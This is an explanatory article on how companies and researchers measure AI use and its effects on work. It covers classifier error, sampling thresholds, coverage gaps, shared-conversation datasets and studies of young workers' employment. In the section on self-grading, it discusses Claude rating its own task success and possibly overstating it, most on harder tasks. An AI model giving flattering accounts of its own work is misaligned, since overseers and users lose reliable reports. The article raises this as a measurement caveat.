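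Another figure is calculated by using a share of conversations as if it were a share of people. Google multiplies its number of monthly users by 14 percent, the share of conversations that are for work, to suggest that between 135 and 260 million people use its AI for work. But if one in seven of each user's conversations were for work, the share would also be about 14 percent, and every user would be using the AI for work.

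### Groups too small to publish

Google deletes every cluster with fewer than 10 different users, and applies the same minimum to any finer breakdown, such as one occupation in one country. Counting users is safer than counting conversations, because one person can send ten similar requests. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of its workplace assistant Copilot, required at least 5 users from 5 client companies. Requiring several companies protects the companies as well as the users, because a pattern from a single bank could reveal what the bank was working on. Publishers also have to keep readers from working out a withheld figure by subtraction, which is possible if a table gives a country's total and the figures for every occupation except one.

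These rules remove rare uses from the data. Google drew a larger sample to make up for the deleted clusters, which restores the total but not the unusual requests. When an occupation is missing from ATLAS, either its members don't use Gemini or too few of them do for Google to show it.

A fixed minimum number of observations also lets in rarer tasks as the sample grows. Anthropic never analyses tasks with fewer than 15 observations, which is 0.015 percent of a sample of 100,000 conversations but only 0.0015 percent of a million. After moving to the larger sample, Anthropic (2026) counted only tasks with at least 200 observations when it estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. With a minimum of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points, only because more tasks counted.

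ATLAS's 21 percent has the same weakness. If Google sampled ten times as many conversations next year, more tasks would reach the 25-user minimum even if nobody had changed how they work. To track this figure over time, researchers should keep the sample size fixed or set the minimum as a share of traffic.

### How often the labels are right

Users rarely state their occupation, let alone their O\*NET task, so nobody has a set of real conversations labeled with the correct occupation and task. Google therefore tested its pipeline on 16,050 work requests and 2,751 personal ones generated by Gemini. Each was written to fit a known category, with typos, fragments and messy attachments for realism. On an even mix of work and personal requests, the classifier correctly distinguished work from non-work 93.7 percent of the time. It assigned 72 percent of clusters to the correct major occupational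 group out of 23, 42 percent to the correct occupation, and 23 percent to the correct task.

Google also asked three of its own raters to judge the labels on 120 real work clusters. They rated 93 percent of the occupation labels and 86 percent of the task labels as reasonable, meaning the label fit or was close enough not to distort the economics.

Task labels can thus be wrong three times in four on one test and acceptable six times in seven on another. This is partly because the categories overlap. Someone who manages a departmental budget could belong under management or finance, and Iscenko and colleagues cite two older studies in which workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's detailed occupation 42 and 48 percent of the time. The raters' test was also lenient. Raters saw the label before they judged it, and they worked from Gemini's summary of the cluster, so they could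 not notice a bad summary. The test on invented requests could overstate or understate accuracy. Gemini's own writing may be unusually easy for it to classify, or it may have written a request that fits another task better than the intended one.

Google responds by relying on broad categories. When it sorts tasks into five types, such as routine cognitive or manual, the label matches the intended type for 70 percent of clusters. It also prefers to report whether a task occurs at all, because it considers this less sensitive to individual mistakes than an exact count. This is only partly true, because an average cluster has about 27 interactions, so a single misplaced cluster could be enough to put a task over the 25-user threshold.

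### Correcting a share for classifier error

Even an accurate classifier can badly distort a category's measured share of usage. Suppose one sorts 1,000 chats into work and personal, and labels 90 percent of each kind correctly. If 100 of the chats are about work, it labels 90 of them as work, along with 90 of the 900 personal chats. The index therefore reports a work share of 18 percent, when the true share is 10 percent.

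To work backwards from the reported share, let *t* be the true share of work chats, *s* the fraction of work chats that the classifier labels correctly, and *c* the fraction of personal chats that it labels correctly. The reported share is

r = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

and solving for the true share gives

t = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With r = 0.18 and both accuracies at 0.9, the corrected estimate is 0.08 / 0.8, or 10 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

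Classification errors make a large difference to ATLAS's estimate of the work share. If Google's classifier is right 93.7 percent of the time for both work and personal chats, a reported work share of 14 percent implies a true share of about 9 percent. But 93.7 percent is an average of *s* and *c*, which Google doesn't report separately. If all the mistakes were work chats labelled as personal, the true share would be 16 percent. If they were all personal chats labelled as work, it would be under 2 percent. Most conversations in these products are clearly personal, but the exact work share is very uncertain.

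The classifier's accuracy on invented requests may not carry over to real ones, either. On 110 public ChatGPT conversations, it agreed with the majority of human raters only 85 percent of the time, though the raters had less detailed instructions and often disagreed with one another. If it labelled 85 percent of work chats and 85 percent of personal chats correctly, mislabelled personal chats would push the reported work share to at least 15 percent. Google reported 14 percent, so the classifier must mislabel personal chats less often on Gemini's own traffic. Measuring how often it does so requires checking a sample of that traffic.

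The correction isn't feasible for O\*NET tasks because it requires knowing how often the classifier mistakes each task for every other task. Google's 16,050 invented work requests are too few to measure this, since there is less than one per task.

### Anthropic's index, from weekly samples to hourly ones

The Anthropic Economic Index began with conversations from January 2025. It sorts them into five kinds of interaction. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over a task. In "directive" use there is little back-and-forth, and in "feedback loops" the user reports back as needed. The other three count as augmentation: learning about something, working on a task with the AI, and asking for comments on one's own work.

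The third report (Anthropic, 2025), published on 15 September 2025, added API traffic and compared countries and US states. On its *Economic Research* page, Anthropic calls the state comparison the first detailed assessment of how AI use differs between states. The index adjusts for population by dividing a place's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, so its share of Claude use was about twice its share of working-age people.

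State scores drew closer together between August and November 2025. Anthropic first estimated that states would close most of the gap in just over two years. But sampling noise alone can make scores appear to converge, because a state that scored too high by chance in August will usually score lower the next time. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated four to five years, though this is so uncertain that convergence could be much slower.

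The share of automated chats rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But between August and November it also changed the model that labels the chats, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such changes usually have modest effects, but a four-point drop is small enough that the new model could explain some of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 chats, a new classifier that mislabelled 6 percent of personal chats instead of 10 would cut the reported work share from 18 to 14.4 percent, even if people used the AI in the same way. Labelling one set of conversations with both models would show how much of the drop came from the change of model.

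The January 2026 report drew on a million chats and a million API records from one week in November 2025, and introduced five new measures. Anthropic produces them by asking Claude set questions about each transcript. They cover:

- how complex the task is, including how long a person would need without AI;
- the skills of the user and of Claude, such as the years of education needed to understand what each wrote;
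- whether the chat is for work, coursework or personal use;
- how much Claude decides for itself;
- whether Claude succeeded.

By these measures, 46 percent of chats were for work, 19 percent for coursework and 35 percent for personal use. The average task would have taken a person working alone 3.1 hours and took about 15 minutes with Claude. Autonomy is separate from automation. For example, someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide.

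Anthropic checked the new chat classifiers against a researcher's ratings of a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. It claims only "directional accuracy", meaning that tasks with higher scores probably have more of what the measure describes. This is good enough for ranking tasks, but correcting an estimated share for misclassified chats requires knowing the classifier's error rates.

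In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones that show use by the hour. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends, and recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. Anthropic also began recording what each conversation produces. The most common outputs are explanations (17 percent) and documents or reports (15 percent).

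The same report linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions, which exposed a problem with sorting chats by occupation. An O\*NET label describes the task, and the person doing it may have quite a different job. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other things, such as writing and data analysis.

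More frequent sampling hasn't yet led to more frequent publication. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public page for exploring the index's data was still marked "Last updated: June 26, 2026".

### ChatGPT and Copilot at work

Counts and colleagues report that work made up 27 percent of consumer ChatGPT use in OpenAI's 2025 study. They put the work share for Copilot at 82 to 89 percent, as one would expect of an assistant that employers provide inside Word and Outlook.

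OpenAI followed with a study of its workplace product, ChatGPT Enterprise. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,446,551 messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted the product. Employers had supplied many of the users' job titles, so the researchers had less need to guess jobs from conversations. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. OpenAI doesn't know how many early-career workers each firm has, so the study can't show whether they are more likely than other staff to use ChatGPT.

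For 973 of these organisations, a classifier sorted 8,696,657 messages into 60 kinds of task. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many users also did legal and financial tasks, but these made up little of the message volume. The number of users would help in deciding which staff to train, and the volume in planning computing capacity.

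Total output, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. These customers accounted for about half the growth, adding three of the six new units for every unit of output at the start. Tokens are only a rough measure of work, because a model that gives longer answers also produces more of them. Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers alike. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to something that affected all customers at once, which could have been a change in the product.

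Microsoft used two main samples, both from February 2026. In the first, which contained 175,274 prompts, almost 60 percent were requests for information or requests to improve existing text. The balance between the two appears to be shifting. In an earlier series, requests for information fell from 38 to 33 percent of prompts between June and September 2025, while requests to improve text rose from under 22 to 28.5 percent.

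The second sample, of 105,000 conversations, records the user's goal separately from what Copilot did. For the bookkeeper, the goal would be checking financial records and Copilot's action would be giving technical advice. An index that recorded only the action would count the conversation as a software trainer's work. Microsoft matched both to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks. Editing documents made up a far larger share of Copilot use than of work in banking, consulting or manufacturing, as estimated from O\*NET. Counts and colleagues suspect this is because O\*NET lists editing as an official duty in only a few jobs, though people in many others do it.

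### Why the companies disagree about automation

| Source | Sample | What gets an automation label | Work share | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATLAS | 14.7 million interactions, April 2026 | A cluster of conversations | 14% in the app and AI Mode; 99% in the API | Under 10% of non-routine cognitive work; over 25% of routine |
| Anthropic, chats | 1 million, November 2025 | A conversation | 46% | 45% |
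| Anthropic, API | 1 million, November 2025 | One request and its answer | 74% | About 75% |
| OpenAI, organisations | 17.4 million messages, six months after adoption | Nothing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft Copilot | 175,274 prompts and 105,000 conversations, February 2026 | Nothing | 82–89% | Not reported |

The definitions alone could produce much of the gap between the automation levels Google and Anthropic report. The bookkeeper asked for a formula, got it and left. Anthropic classifies this as directive use, which it counts as automation. Google compares the request with the whole O\*NET task, and a formula is only one part of checking the accounts. The two companies could therefore report very different levels of automation from the same chats.

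Google and Anthropic also apply their labels to different units. Google gives each cluster a single label. If 30 percent of users in every cluster handed over the whole task and 70 percent wanted help with a draft, every cluster would be labeled "partial drafting" and measured automation would drop from 30 percent to zero. Google acknowledges that a cluster may mix several purposes. Anthropic's API figures probably overstate automation, because each record is one request and one answer with no link to earlier ones, so a long exchange can look like a series of separate instructions.

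Results can differ between products even when the company and the labels stay the same. On a five-point scale, Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in its coding tool, Claude Code, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of this gap comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in the chat and office products and one prompt in Claude Code.

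The products' users also differ. About a third of chats on Claude.ai involve computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, whereas Google's AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users who came to it through a search engine. Iscenko and colleagues say ATLAS offers no evidence that AI is about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. This is weak reassurance because their sample excludes paid API traffic and Google's coding agent, where companies are most likely to hand over whole tasks to AI.

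A fair comparison of the companies' classifiers would take little work. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Google and Microsoft already use to develop or check their classifiers. If each company labelled the same few thousand conversations and published the results, anyone could see how much of the disagreement in their findings comes from the labels and how much from the users.

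### When a model grades its own work

Anthropic measures success by having Claude judge whether it completed each task. Claude rated 67 percent of chats and 49 percent of API records as successful. These ratings are useful for comparing tasks. The success rate was 78 percent for help with personal life and 61 percent for software development, and it falls as tasks get longer, which matches the results of separate tests. If Claude overestimates its success by about the same amount on every kind of task, the ranking still holds. But spotting a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, so Claude may overestimate most on the tasks it does worst. In that case, the real gap between easy and hard tasks is wider than the ratings suggest.

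The lower grade for API records is hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that chats score higher because people can clarify and correct until they get what they want. Another possible explanation is that the grade covers only one exchange, so it leaves out a fix made in the next.

A grade based on a transcript can't show what happened afterwards. The bookkeeper's formula might work on the first page of invoices but miss every duplicate with a different reference number. The bakery would discover this weeks later, when a supplier returned a payment, and the transcript would still look like a success. Alibaba had a better test in its trial with support agents because it could check whether the customer came back.

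Anthropic also uses these grades in its productivity forecasts. When it multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, its estimate of the gain in annual productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for API traffic. If the grades overstate how often Claude succeeds, the lower estimates are still too high.

Anthropic could also use the correction for classifier error on Claude's grades if it could check a sample of them against real results, such as whether code passed its tests. Suppose the check showed that Claude marks 95 percent of its successes as successful, but also marks 40 percent of its failures as successful. A reported success rate of 67 percent would then mean a true rate of (0.67 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 49 percent.

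## Finding what usage records leave out

A company's sample of chats comes only from its own products, and usually from only some of them, so it can give a misleading picture of AI use even if every chat is labeled correctly. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic counted 45 percent of Claude chats as automation. The share for AI use in general may differ, depending on how much use happens elsewhere and how different that use is.

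Let *w* be the share of all AI use that an index covers, *a* the automated share of that use, and *b* the automated share of the rest. The automated share of all use is then

t = w × a + (1 − w) × b.

Nobody knows *b*, the automated share of the missing use, but it must be between 0 and 1. Suppose an index covers 60 percent of all AI use, and 45 percent of that is automated. The automated share of all use is then between 27 percent, if none of the missing use is automated, and 67 percent, if all of it is. For most AI use to be automated, *b* would have to be above 57.5 percent. That is plausible, since Anthropic put automation at about 75 percent of its API traffic, so this index couldn't settle whether people mostly hand tasks over to AI. If the index covered 95 percent of use, the range would shrink to between 43 and 48 percent, which would show that people mostly don't.

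In practice *w* is also unknown, because nobody measures total AI use. For each way that use can go unrecorded, an analyst has to judge how much is missing and whether the omission raises or lowers the figure.

### Seven coverage gaps

**Other companies' customers.** An index built from one company's traffic leaves out people who use only a rival's product. This matters especially when comparing countries, because a country's low Gemini use may just mean that few people there use Google's apps. Iscenko and colleagues adjust for this, and the adjustment works if people without Google's apps are about as likely to take up AI as people with them.

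**Excluded products and accounts.** Google's ATLAS covers the Gemini app, which has over 900 million monthly users, but not AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which have more than 2.5 billion users. OpenAI's 2025 study covered only consumer ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, it also excluded messages from people who were under 18, were logged out or had opted out of training, so most schoolchildren are missing. The business products it left out are probably more automated. By mid-2026, agents accounted for a majority of the output tokens among OpenAI's business customers, according to show notes for The Context Window Podcast's *I read the AI usage reports so you*.

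Some business customers' contracts require the provider to delete each request once the model has answered it. The provider can still count requests and tokens for billing, but it has no text to classify, as with Google's paid API. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the most reason to insist on deletion, so a usage index may especially understate financial, medical and legal work.

**Open-weight models run privately.** If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no AI company receives its staff's questions. Download counts reveal little about usage, because one download may serve ten thousand employees or none. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. Such data can show developers switching between models, but it doesn't include requests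 that stay on the hospital's own servers.

**AI built into other software.** Suppose the bakery's accounting program uses a language model to sort receipts. The model's provider sells to the software company and may not know that the bakery exists. The bookkeeper may not realise that the program uses AI, so a survey could miss it too. This gap is probably growing. In *How people use AI in 2026*, Alexander (2026) summarises a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries in which AI use had risen, especially inside other applications.

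**People who use several assistants.** If 100 people use one assistant, 40 use another and 30 use both, adding the two companies' totals gives 140 users, when there are only 110. Overlap also distorts what each company learns about its users. Someone who writes reports with Claude and plans holidays with ChatGPT looks like a purely professional user to Anthropic and a purely personal one to OpenAI.

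Usage records leave out people who don't use AI, and they contain little from occasional users because each conversation usually counts equally. The blog post *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) cites Gallup figures showing that 19 percent of Generation Z never use AI and another 31 percent use it only monthly or every few months.

### Checking an index against a survey

A survey of workers can include both non-users and customers of every provider. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. They asked for each worker's occupation, looked up its ten most important tasks in O\*NET, and asked which of these the worker regularly did and which they used generative AI for. They compared the results with task shares from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot logs.

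The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The companies' logs therefore differ from one another as well as from the survey.

Bick and colleagues think much of this comes from labelling rather than coverage. An O\*NET task combines an activity with its occupational purpose, and a classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it assigns a generic task. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists this task. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs and 22 percent in the survey.

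A mismatch with a survey is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify a coverage gap. Comparing broad activities removes some of the labelling problem. At that level, writing is the most common use in both the ChatGPT logs and earlier waves of the survey. A difference that persisted there would be better evidence that the logs lack certain kinds of user. The two still needn't match exactly, because the survey measures the share of workers who use AI for a given activity, while the logs measure the share of chats.

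### The AI Observatory

Surveys can't show what people type, so outsiders depend on conversations that users have agreed to share. The AI Observatory, a public platform that appeared in August 2026, combines seven datasets of such conversations from earlier research. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the platform covers 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 users and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The conversations contain 85,633 turns, each a prompt and its answer, or about three and a half per conversation.

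Anka Reuel of Stanford, who led the project with Shayne Longpre of MIT, objects that no one independent can verify the companies' reports. The team also found that use varied between models, even models from the same company. Company reports tended not to show this variation.

Sensitive conversations are far more common in the Observatory than in company figures. Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that the researchers applied Anthropic's filtering method to their own data, and gives these comparisons:

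| Kind of conversation | Observatory | Anthropic's published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Adult and illicit topics | 7.9% | 2.1% |

If filtering alone caused these differences, the filter must have removed at least 23 percent of all conversations, and more if it also removed harmless ones. Of 1,000 conversations in the Observatory, 275 would involve harassment or hate. Removing *x* of those and nothing else leaves a share of (275 − x) / (1,000 − x), which falls to 5.66 percent when *x* is about 232.

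But filtering may not be the main cause. Claude's users differ from the Observatory's, and the two sets of labels may differ too. The blog also leaves unclear whether the Observatory's percentages describe the conversations before or after filtering. If they describe the conversations left after filtering, the filter can't explain the gap. To measure a filter's effect, researchers should run it on one set of conversations, label them all with the same classifier, and compare each category before and after.

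The Observatory also has coverage gaps. People who agree to share their chats may withhold the most private ones, which would make even its high figures for sensitive topics too low. But a free research chatbot may also attract people who want things that ordinary products refuse to write, which would push those figures up. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

The mix of datasets also affects the measured share of work use. Ready Thoughts reports that roughly half of the Observatory's conversations were related to work, whereas OpenAI put work at about 30 percent of consumer ChatGPT use. Both figures could be accurate for their own samples. The Observatory's figure depends partly on how many conversations its researchers took from each of the seven datasets, and taking more from one with many programmers would raise the work share.

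Comparisons between models are even weaker. The 52 models average about 470 conversations each, so a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of at least 4.5 percentage points. The models' conversations also came from different datasets. One of the seven, WildChat, contains only conversations with OpenAI's models, so a difference between ChatGPT and Claude could reflect a difference between WildChat's users and another project's volunteers.

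The Observatory's data are also getting old. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that, in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Many of them started using AI this often after the Observatory's data end.

### What WildChat reveals, and what distorts it

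Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering access to ChatGPT through a Hugging Face page to people who agreed to have their conversations published. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed more than 500,000 of WildChat's English-language conversations and found that more than a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. They note that usually only companies with proprietary access can see use in such detail.

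A few very active ChatGPT users produced much of the fiction, and some asked for variations of one story for months, so it doesn't follow that a third of users write fiction with it. If 99 people each hold one conversation about something else and one person asks for 50 stories in separate conversations, fiction makes up 34 percent of the conversations but involves 1 percent of the users. A regulator worried about compulsive use would want to know about that one person, but someone estimating how many people read AI fiction should count users.

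The later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, has more serious problems:

- **Removed conversations.** The standard public version has 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million that were classed as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). That is about a third of the original. A researcher who used this version to check a company's figures for sexual or hateful content would be comparing one filtered dataset with another, and might wrongly conclude that the company had left little out.
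- **Automated traffic.** *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) traces more than 200,000 conversations, or about 6 percent, to what was probably a single online agent posing as a character called Zexy in a gaming chat group. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of identical prompt templates for jobs such as translation, and therefore used only conversations from before September 2024.
- **Shared addresses.** WildChat links a person's conversations through a scrambled version of their internet address, which a whole office may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped 3,099 addresses that showed signs of sharing or had more than 161 conversations. They accounted for 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the total. The rule probably also removed some real heavy users, such as those who kept asking for new versions of a story.

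These problems make trends in WildChat hard to interpret. Ready Thoughts reports that the Observatory found WildChat conversations growing longer, with more small talk, and the models becoming less likely to say they were chatbots. People may have changed how they use AI, but the mix of visitors and models also changed.

Other collections avoid some of this. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States and covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health is the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. This is far below the Observatory's 44.2 percent for health and relationships, but Rutgers counts only the main subject of each conversation, so a request for help with a report that also mentions a bad back wouldn't count as health. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1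 million prompts from the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid volunteers. Such a panel can follow one person across both assistants, which neither company can do from its own records. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers 142,808 conversations from links that people posted publicly on five platforms. People thought these conversations were worth showing to others, so they probably include few dull or embarrassing requests.

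Weighting a panel by age and sex helps if young people are over-represented, but it can't correct for willingness to share. A 50-year-old who hands over a chat history may use AI quite differently from one who refuses. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, since few employers would let staff donate conversations about clients.

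### Pooling several providers

Combining companies' records narrows the first gap, provided that each company gets the right weight. Suppose provider A handles 80 percent of conversations, of which 30 percent are for work, and provider B handles the other 20 percent, of which 60 percent are for work. The work share of the combined traffic is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 percent.

A simple average of the two companies' figures gives 45 percent, because it weights B's customers as if there were four times as many of them.

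The right weights also depend on the question. Suppose B's conversations are four times as long as A's, so the two companies process the same number of tokens. If work and personal conversations are equally long within each company, work accounts for 45 percent of all tokens. Someone studying how often people turn to AI for work would use the 36 percent figure, while someone planning data centres would use 45 percent. To estimate the share of people who use AI for work, an analyst would need to know how many people use both products, which neither set of weights shows.

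Companies rarely publish traffic in comparable units, so the weights must come from other sources. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb to compare chatbot use across countries and demographic groups. Such data could supply rough weights for consumer chatbots, but website visits don't include API calls and would miss phone app use.

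Even perfect weights can't account for providers outside the pool. If A and B together handle 90 percent of all conversations, the formula for *t* gives a work share of between 32 and 42 percent across all providers.

### The Brookings proposal

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a way to get the missing weights. Its Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea from the policy group SeedAI, would combine official and private surveys with telemetry from the major AI providers. Providers already meter the tokens or queries they process. They would convert these counts into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", so that text from one company's model and images from another's could be added together. They would then group the totals by the customer's industry and location, remove anything that identifies a customer, and report the results. The standards agency NIST would set the rules for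 counting.

The surveys would be the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and the Gallup Workplace Panel, which now asks workers about AI every quarter. In late 2025, nearly 26 percent of Gallup's respondents used AI daily or frequently during the week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year. Brookings compares the result to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of economic growth, which improves as new data arrive.

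| Coverage gap | With the Brookings index |
|---|---|
| Other companies' customers | Closed for every provider that takes part |
| Excluded products | Closed if providers must report all of them |
| Requests deleted under contract | Volume known; purpose still unknown |
| Open-weight models run privately | Open; surveys can show that a firm uses AI, but not its tokens |
| AI built into other software | Tokens counted, but probably under the software maker's industry |
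| People who use several assistants | Total volume correct; surveys needed to count people |
| People who use none | Covered by the surveys |

The common unit would be hard to define. An advertising agency that makes 10,000 images a day would use the equivalent of 10 million tokens a day if each image counted as 1,000 tokens, or 50 million if each counted as 5,000. Advertising could rank above or below law depending on that choice, and Brookings wants officials to use the index to decide which industries need retraining programmes.

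AI inside other software is the most damaging of the remaining gaps because its use gets attributed to the wrong industry. If 5,000 bakeries rely on an accounting program that calls a language model, the index would show heavy use by one software company and none by the bakeries. Officials would then see AI spreading through the software industry and miss that it was changing bookkeeping jobs in small shops. The accounting company knows which industries its customers belong to, so whoever runs the index could require large API customers like it to also report their token use by customer industry.

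## Linking AI use to jobs, output and other outcomes

Measuring whether AI has eliminated bookkeeping jobs requires an estimate of how many bookkeepers would be employed if AI had never spread. Nobody can observe that number, and even an index that assigned every token to the right industry would not supply it. In Alibaba's randomised trial, agents without the assistant served as the comparison group, but no government can randomly assign AI to occupations. Researchers instead compare occupations that AI could change a great deal with occupations it could hardly change, and the result depends on how similar the two groups would have been without AI.

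### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

Economists call the usual method difference in differences. They sort occupations by exposure and measure employment before and after AI spread, normally with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line. Then they subtract the change in the unexposed occupations from the change in the exposed ones. If employment falls 12 percent in exposed occupations and 3 percent in unexposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is

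−12 − (−3) = −9 percentage points.

The 3 percent reflects whatever affected everyone, such as a weak economy. The other 9 points measure AI's effect only if employment in both groups would have changed equally without AI.

Remote work could produce the same gap. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 jobs, and people can do 800 of the exposed jobs from home but only 200 of the unexposed ones. Suppose also that AI has no effect, but employers cut 15 percent of the jobs that people can do from home because they find it hard to train new staff remotely.

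| | Home-based jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 800 → 680 | 200 → 200 | 1,000 → 880 | −12% |
| Not exposed to AI | 200 → 170 | 800 → 800 | 1,000 → 970 | −3% |

The estimate is again 9 points, and AI caused none of it. A researcher could catch the mistake by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within each column, since home-based jobs fall by 15 percent in both rows. But this check relies on the two small cells, which hold few occupations in real data. Examples are bank tellers and receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed.

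AI may also affect the comparison group. If each group has 1,000 workers and 50 young people become electricians instead of programmers, employment falls 5 percent in the exposed group and rises 5 percent in the unexposed group. The method then gives an effect of 10 percentage points, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known results come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. There was no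 comparable gap among experienced workers.

Earlier versions of the paper reported a relative decline of 13 percent, using data through July 2025, and then 16 percent, using data through September. Those figures came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the current 19 percent. By the current measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

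The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in unexposed occupations. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, by researchers at the San Francisco Fed, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the main cause is that fewer people move straight into work from outside the labour force, as new graduates do.

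Research from the Budget Lab at Yale seems to contradict this. Its researchers examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after November 2022, and describe a broadly stable labour market in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their later work, summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), uses the monthly CPS household survey and again finds little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up that adjusts for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations finds no relationship.

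The two results are compatible because young workers in highly exposed occupations are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A gap of 21 points in that group equals 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 0.9 percent of all jobs in the sample. Even if employers hired no older workers to compensate, the overall mix of occupations would change by less than one point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent.

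### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the gap, it should have opened after people began using AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests this with unemployment insurance claims. It calculates a monthly unemployment risk for each broad occupational group by dividing the number of claimants from the group by the number of people employed in it. In the latest version, from October 2026, this risk starts rising in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levels off afterwards.

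US interest rates began a steep climb in March 2022. ChatGPT's release appears to have had a large effect unless the statistical model allows exposed occupations to react more strongly to interest rates, in which case there is no significant extra effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites work by Iscenko, who also worked on Google's ATLAS, and Curto Millet, in which job postings for exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

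Unemployment claims reveal little about new graduates' job prospects, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. If employers stopped hiring juniors but kept their existing staff, claims would barely rise. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and this decline too began before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs overall, which suggests a wider problem for graduates.

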